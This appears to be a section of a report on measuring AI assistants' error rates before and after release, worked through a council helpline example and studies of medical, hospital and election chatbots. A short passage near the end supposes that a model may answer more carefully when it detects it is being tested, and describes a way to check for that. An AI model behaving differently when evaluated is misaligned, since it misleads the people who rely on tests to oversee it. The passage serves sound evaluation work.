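Field testing can uncover problems that nobody thought to script. *Reality Check* (2025) describes it as observing people over several sessions, in partly controlled conditions, as they adapt to the technology. The council recruits 30 residents through a local advice centre, and an officer corrects any wrong answers before the residents leave. Some residents might paste in whole letters, or stop reading after the first sentence of a reply. An answer that begins "Yes, you may qualify" and lists the exceptions below could mislead those who stop there,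 even though every statement in it is true.

Residents' ratings can't replace the officers' marking. In NIST's field tests of the travel planner and the meal planner, risk scores were lower in the testers' questionnaires than in the assessors' annotations. Users may have overlooked some faults, though the two groups also answered different questions. Before calibration, even trained assessors answered "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules. The council's officers need that option too, and a senior colleague to settle the cases where they use it.

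The officers also record which documents the assistant opened. IMDA calls this component testing and points out that an application can give a correct answer even after retrieving irrelevant documents. For example, if the appeal deadline hasn't changed since 2023, an assistant that relies on guidance written that year will still give the right date, but its answer will be wrong once the deadline changes.

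Juhasz and colleagues found that their annotators often couldn't tell whether a passage answered a question without knowing which document it came from. To judge whether a passage describes Tajikistan's approach to climate change, for example, an annotator has to know whether Tajikistan published the document. A savings limit is similarly hard to judge without a year, so the council may need to attach a title and date to every passage its search tool returns.

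### Asking the same question again

A single run can miss an error that appears only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measures how consistently 18 models correctly answer 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. In the strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every run.

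The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they earned full credit on only 85.8% of the families. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4%. It therefore made at least one mistake in about one family in thirteen, a rate much higher than its rate of wrong answers.

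These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but the helpline handles only text. Each prompt is also a single question, with no follow-up, documents or search tool.

The method is easy to copy. The officers choose 50 common questions whose answer is a figure or date, so that simple software can mark the replies. They word each question in four ways and ask each version five times, which gives 1,000 replies.

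Repeating questions helps to locate the fault. Suppose two assistants each give wrong answers 3% of the time, and each question is asked five times. The first assistant is always wrong on the same 3% of questions and always right on the rest, so it gets 97% of questions right all five times. The second has a 3% chance of error each time it answers any question, so it gets only about 86% right all five times (0.97⁵). The first probably has a few bad documents, which the council can replace. The second has a more general problem, and the council may need a different model or a check on each reply before residents see it.

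Repeating questions is no substitute for adding new ones. Qwen3-Next-80B's 40.9% rate in the RIKER test came from 88 replies, eight to each of only 11 questions. Its rate was 9.6% on a larger set of documents with 30 such questions. Roig also ran an expanded test with 300 questions for each of four document sets.

### What 400 cases can show

The officers mark the 400 sampled cases and find 12 errors, a rate of 3%. Another 400 cases would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. Here the Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a range of about 1.7% to 5.2%. With 10,000 enquiries a month, that is about 170 to 520 residents with a wrong answer.

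The sample includes only 20 cases about appeals and eviction, the enquiries where errors do the most harm. If the assistant made a serious error in 5% of such cases, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that a sample of 20 contained no serious errors. The officers therefore add 280 such cases, to make 300.

The officers find no serious errors in the 300 cases, so they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a test finds no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 cases without an error to show that a rate is below one in a thousand. The helpline gets 500 enquiries a month about appeals and eviction, so a rate of 1% would mean five residents a month who could lose a home or a right of appeal.

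Because the officers added extra cases of one type, they can't calculate the overall error rate by dividing all errors by all cases. They have to weight each type's error rate by its share of the traffic.

| Type of enquiry | Share of traffic | Errors / cases | Error rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, contacts and forms | 40% | 1 / 160 | 0.6% | 0.25% |
| Who qualifies, and for how much | 35% | 6 / 140 | 4.3% | 1.50% |
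| Changes, such as a new job or a lodger | 20% | 4 / 80 | 5.0% | 1.00% |
| Appeals and threatened eviction | 5% | 24 / 300 | 8.0% | 0.40% |
| All enquiries | 100% | 35 / 680 | | 3.15% |

The weighted error rate is 3.15%. Simple division would give 35 / 680, or 5.1%, which is higher because appeals and eviction make up 44% of the cases but only 5% of the traffic. The weighted rate estimates how many residents get a wrong answer, but it doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. None of the 24 errors about appeals and eviction was serious, but their 8% error rate is the highest of the four types, and the council may decide to send all of these enquiries to an adviser.

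### Setting the threshold before seeing the results

IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before the test and leaves the number to each organisation, because a tool for medical diagnosis needs a higher standard than one for general enquiries. The council bases its own on the service it already has. It marks a large sample of past replies by human advisers in the same way, finds that about 5% contained an error, and agrees on three conditions for release:

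- The upper end of the 95% interval for errors in the 400 sampled cases must be below 5%.
- The 300 cases about appeals and eviction must contain no serious errors.
- The assistant must pass on to an adviser no more than 10% of the questions it could have answered.

With 12 errors in 400 cases, the upper end of the interval is 5.2%, so the assistant fails the first condition by 0.2 percentage points. If the council had not written down the threshold, someone would probably have argued that the assistant should pass because its 3% error rate is lower than the advisers'.

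The officers could have foreseen this problem. Under their rule, the assistant passes with 11 errors and fails with 12. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% would make 12 errors on average, so it would fail slightly more than half the time. With 800 cases, it would pass about three times in four. A council that can't run 800 cases has to accept sometimes rejecting a system that is good enough.

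Retesting the assistant until it passes makes it more likely to pass by luck. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 5% has about a 2% chance of passing each time, and about a 10% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing the same 400 cases would be worse, because the developers could fix those answers and leave similar errors in place.

The council agreed beforehand to allow one retest on fresh cases. The officers trace 5 of the 12 errors to superseded documents and remove all such documents from the collection. In a new sample of 400 cases, they find 7 errors, a rate of 1.8% with an interval of about 0.9% to 3.6%. The assistant also meets the other two conditions, and the council releases it.

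### Sampling after release

Residents may ask a live assistant questions that weren't in the test, the council's rules will change, and the supplier may update the model. The council therefore samples 2,000 conversations a month. Its officers can't read them all, so a second language model compares the replies with the documents and flags any that look wrong.

This grader also makes mistakes, and a single accuracy figure can hide them. Juhasz and colleagues tested four models as graders on 1,009 answers from their climate project. Experts had judged that 157 of these answers broke the project's rules, such as those on impartiality and keeping to the sources.

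| Grader | Violations caught | Flags that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 34.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.1% | 54.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 86.5% | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 48.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% |

Llama 3.1 had the highest accuracy but missed more than half of the violations. Most of the answers were sound, so it could score well by flagging few of them. The researchers chose Gemini 1.5 Pro because they cared more about catching violations than about avoiding false alarms. All four models are now old, but the trade-off applies to newer graders too.

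The council checks its grader on 100 conversations that officers have marked as wrong and 200 marked as sound. The grader flags 90 of the wrong ones (90%) and passes 192 of the sound ones (96%). In the first sample after April's new rates take effect, it flags 160 of the 2,000 conversations (8%).

Some of these flags are false alarms, and the grader has missed some errors. Let r be the true error rate. The grader flags 90% of the wrong conversations and 4% of the sound ones, so

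0.08 = 0.90 × r + 0.04 × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.86,

or about 4.7%. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms.

The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on the grader's false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 200 sound conversations. The grader wrongly flagged 8 of them, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.0% to 7.7%. The assistant's true error rate would be 6.8% if the false-alarm rate were 2.0%, and 0.4% if it were 7.7%. From these figures alone, the council can't tell whether the assistant has become worse since its release.

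To find out, officers can spend a few days reading all 160 flagged conversations and a random 300 of the 1,840 that the grader passed. They confirm 84 errors in the flagged conversations, which removes the uncertainty about false alarms. They find 2 errors in the random sample, which suggests about 12 among all 1,840. That makes about 96 errors in 2,000 conversations, or 4.8%, well above the 1.8% at release.

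Most of the confirmed errors involve the new rates, because someone uploaded the April rate table without removing the old one. The officers delete the old table and add the failed questions to a set that they rerun after every change to the documents, the instructions or the model. They keep these questions out of the monthly random sample, because past failures would accumulate there and the sample's error rate would no longer match the rate residents experience.

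## Whether scenario-based tests predict errors in use

The council released its assistant after a test found errors in 1.8% of cases. Using that figure to predict errors in use requires the same kind of evidence as using a benchmark score. People who judge a system only in its setting expect such a test to predict errors better than any general score, but hardly anyone has checked whether it does.

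### What a successful forecast would look like

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome that people use it to forecast. To measure it for a scenario-based test, a researcher would need:

- a test score that someone recorded before release
- an error rate from a random sample of real use after release
- the same version of the system both times
- the same definition of an error both times

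If nobody recorded the score in advance, a vendor could run several tests and publish the one that best matched the later results. The version matters because systems change. The council's officers found errors in 4.8% of conversations in April, but this doesn't prove the original test wrong, because someone had added a new rate table after the test. If the test counts wrong answers and the later audit counts unsupported claims, the two rates can differ even when the system's behavior hasn't changed.

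A study of one system can only show whether a test accurately predicts that system's error rate in use. Checking whether the test ranks systems correctly requires many systems, and even ten would give only a rough answer. If test scores and errors in use had a correlation of 0.6 across ten systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

No published study of hallucination seems to meet all four conditions, and only a few come close. OpenAI's hallucination counts on ChatGPT prompts can be compared with public benchmarks, but not with a test built for one use. Deployers keep their customers' conversations private, and a company that finds its forecast was poor has little reason to publish it.

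Researchers at the University of Maryland built VIOLETS, a chatbot that answers questions about voting. To check it before the 2026 election, they plan to have a language model play a voter while software assesses whether the chatbot's replies are true. A randomised trial then compares people who use the chatbot with people who search official election information and people who do neither. If the researchers marked the real conversations by the same rules as the simulated ones, they could check how well the chatbot's errors in simulation predicted its errors in use.

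### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

The most careful comparison of test scores with results from real people comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a patient and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. In one description, a student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

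Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home.

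The researchers also ran the task without people in two ways. They gave the models the full scenarios directly, and they had a language model play the patient and consult the other models.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

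A developer who tested only the models would have expected about 95% of users to name a relevant condition, but only about a third did. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among model users, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

The low figure for people reflects every conversation that ended without the person naming a relevant condition, whatever the reason, so it is not a hallucination rate. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people. That means roughly 26 of the 60 points between the first row and the last were lost because the model never named a relevant condition, and the other 34 or so because people left the model's correct suggestion out of their answer.

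In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Some models also made false or misleading statements. One recommended a partial American phone number and then "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

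The models' scores on exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the same models. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

Simulated patients were not much better predictors. When the task was choosing the right action, a scenario that went ten points better in simulation went only two to three points better with people. For naming a condition, the researchers found no relationship, though ten scenarios per model were too few to rule out a modest one.

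These comparisons mostly show whether a test predicts which scenarios will go badly. They are much weaker evidence about which model a buyer should choose, because they cover only three models. Command R+ did worst when the models were tested alone (90.8%, compared with 99.2% for Llama 3), yet it named a relevant condition in more of its conversations with people than either of the others. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

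The participants were also acting out written scenarios. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can convey and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may be frightened or in pain. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better.

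How closely a scenario-based test matches actual use depends on who supplies the facts. A health chatbot for the public relies on what a patient thinks to mention, so a test that supplies every symptom leaves out the hardest part, which is learning the symptoms from the patient. A tool that reads hospital records directly avoids that problem, so a test on complete records is much closer to its actual use.

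### A summarising tool in seven hospitals

Mount Sinai, a health system with seven hospitals, evaluated one such tool in 2026. It is part of the hospitals' Epic record system and summarises a patient's notes for clinicians. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the study, in which Bodanki and colleagues evaluated 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

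The researchers built an AI system that split each summary into small factual units and flagged those it judged to be hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared its judgements with doctors' on another five. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary. The 12% in the headline is a share of units, and the share of summaries with at least one flag must be higher.

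The detector and the doctors agreed on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. Three disagreements per hundred units is a lot when the measured error rate is 12%. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all nine were false alarms, to about 15%, if all nine were missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to show how well the detector works for different kinds of patient.

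The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. A test could still forecast the overall error rate, because an average over hundreds of summaries can be stable even when individual summaries vary. But a hospital can't check one summary of a patient's record and assume that the next doctor will see the same content.

The study is more useful evidence about the tool than a general benchmark. But it has no earlier test score to compare with the 11.79%, so it can't show whether a test would have predicted the problem. Another study's score can't be used instead. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences when GPT-4 wrote notes from mock consultations, an eighth of the Mount Sinai rate, but the product, task, unit and grader all differed.

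Summaries can also mislead by leaving things out. The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. That may be too harsh, since hospital notes repeat one another and many are irrelevant to the current visit. Someone would have to count the important facts missing from the summaries to determine whether the criticism is fair.

### Why reports from users can't fill the gap

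Most other hospital evidence comes from asking staff which errors they noticed. Like the count of false citations in court filings, it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. After the hospital opened it to all staff, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations over five months, but the volume of feedback fell. Yuksel concludes that people report less once a tool becomes routine. A hospital that used the volume of feedback to measure errors would have concluded that the assistant was improving.

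The share of staff who report hallucinations in a survey doesn't measure how often a tool produces them. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff reported hallucinations from a tool that listens to consultations and writes the notes. The error rate could still be low. If one note in a hundred contained a hallucination and each person carefully read 63 notes, about 47% of staff would see at least one.

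Negative ratings are also hard to interpret. Physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* rated 75 of 208 AI summaries negatively, but they complained about excessive length and slow generation as well as false information. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that hallucinations were rare in a live tool, according to physicians' feedback. That may be true, or the physicians may have missed some. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of the summaries against the patients' records.

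### Chatbots and the rules for voting

Election information is a good subject for scenario-based tests because the right answers are public and a wrong one can cause someone to lose their vote. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report results for seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit's researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

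In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of all answers, the error was serious enough to mislead a voter, for example by causing someone to miss a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

A buyer might have expected the opposite order from AA-Omniscience, where Claude Opus 4.7 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5. If the voting test measured the products that voters use, the general score would have been a strikingly poor predictor here, but Anthropic disputes that the test measured those products.

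In part of the test, questions went to Claude through Anthropic's developer interface, which lets other companies' software use the model directly. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive as a result. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web version.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a model without its usual instructions and safeguards is a different system. The nonprofit's reply addresses it, but the strength of that reply depends on how many questions the web check included. A tester would need to ask about 300 questions through each interface, preferably on the same days, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 33% and 23%. The disputed figure may be the more relevant one for a company building its own voting guide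 through the developer interface.

The questions may be less realistic than they look. People type short phrases into a search box, but they may give a chatbot some background, such as that they moved last month, and then ask a follow-up. Language also matters, since 32% of questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

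Other tests in 2026 found quite different rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, covers a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all their questions, which also covered candidates and their policies. Each study may be accurate on its own terms, but 36% and 5% can't both be a voter's risk of getting a wrong answer. A test on the right subject can still be far off if its questions or its definition of an error don't match how the system is used.

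None of these studies examined the answers that voters received in their own conversations, but the developers could. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of what people asked in 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, which would be about 1,300 conversations in a sample of that size. If Anthropic checked the answers in them, it could estimate an error rate to within about two percentage points, and anyone could then compare it with the nonprofit's figure.

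### What can change after the test

A test result can become outdated because the developer can change the product without telling the testers. States United's *AI and Elections* found that, during its study of voting information, Google's AI search results began to replace written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026. The change was uneven and seemed greater for election questions. An error rate measured the previous autumn would have applied to written answers that many users no longer received.

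Updates can also make a test overstate a system's current errors. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT could now draw on registration rules, deadlines and polling places compiled with election officials. The nonprofit published its results six days later, so some of the ChatGPT answers in its October sample may predate the change.

A business that uses a model through a developer interface can often keep using the same version until the supplier withdraws it. It still needs to look for changes in search tools and documents, and small changes in the error rate are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 4%, the business would have to check about 1,100 replies for errors from before the change and as many from after it.

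A system's error rate can change when users ask different questions, even if the system stays the same. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. Suppose an assistant gets 20% of voting questions wrong and 2% of all others. If voting questions go from 0.5% to 5% of its traffic, its overall error rate rises only from 2.1% to 2.9%, but the share of conversations with a wrong answer about voting rises tenfold.

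If the test reported an error rate for each kind of question, the deployer can correct for a change in the mix by weighting each rate by that kind's new share. The correction fails when the questions within a kind also change. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing how to vote on judges and ballot measures than in better-known contests. A test built around registration deadlines would be a poor guide to how the assistant answers those requests.

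A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, with complete sentences, invented names and one checkable answer. If these signs make a model answer more carefully, the test will underestimate its errors in use. It is unclear how much this affects factual errors. A deployer can make tests harder to detect by using real customers' wording, and can check for obvious signs by having a second model sort test cases from real conversations. If the second model does much better than chance, the system under test might also be able to distinguish them.

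Developers can tune a system to a test without meaning to. Suppose a team writes ten versions of an assistant's instructions, all with a true error rate of 5%, and tries each on 400 cases. If each version gets its own cases, the best one will show an error rate of about 3.3% on average, by luck alone. With the same cases for all ten, the effect will be smaller because the versions will share some errors, but the team may also start writing instructions that suit those cases. A final run on cases the team has never seen removes both problems, as long as the team doesn't then choose a different version.

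### Whether a flawed local test still beats a general score

Defenders of local testing can accept these weaknesses and reply that a buyer has to choose on some basis, so a local test only has to be better than a general score. A general score has most of the same weaknesses and also measures a different task from the buyer's.

The available evidence mostly supports scenario-based tests. For OpenAI's reasoning models, errors in biographies without browsing predicted errors with browsing much better than SimpleQA accuracy did. In HalluHard, one model did better than another without web search but worse with it, so the test without search would have misled a buyer who planned to deploy with search. In the medical experiment, tests with simulated patients overestimated people's success rate at naming a condition by at least 26 percentage points, but testing the models alone overestimated it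 by 60.

All three comparisons suggest that tests predict errors better when they more closely resemble actual use. But the first covers models from one developer, the second only two models, and the third only one task. None compares a deployer's own test with errors in that deployer's product. The medical experiment also shows that a more realistic test can estimate the overall error rate more accurately and still fail to predict which cases will go wrong.

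The reply is weakest when the local test is small and the candidates are similar. A test's correlation with errors in use is roughly

ρ × √R, where R = s² / (s² + e(1 − e)/n).

Here ρ is the correlation the test would have if it had unlimited cases, s is the standard deviation of the systems' true error rates, e is their average error rate and n is the number of cases. R is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between systems rather than chance.

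Suppose a local test has a ρ of 0.9 and uses 200 cases, the average error rate is 5%, and a general score has a correlation of 0.4 with errors in use. If the systems' true error rates typically differ from the average by 2 percentage points, the local test's correlation with errors in use is about 0.71, so it is clearly the better predictor. If the rates typically differ by only half a point, the local test's correlation falls to about 0.28, and the general score predicts better. The local test would then need about 470 cases to match the general score.

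This calculation favors the general score, because that score's correlation would probably also fall among such similar systems. It also assumes that each system is tested on different cases. Using the same cases for all of them would reduce the noise.
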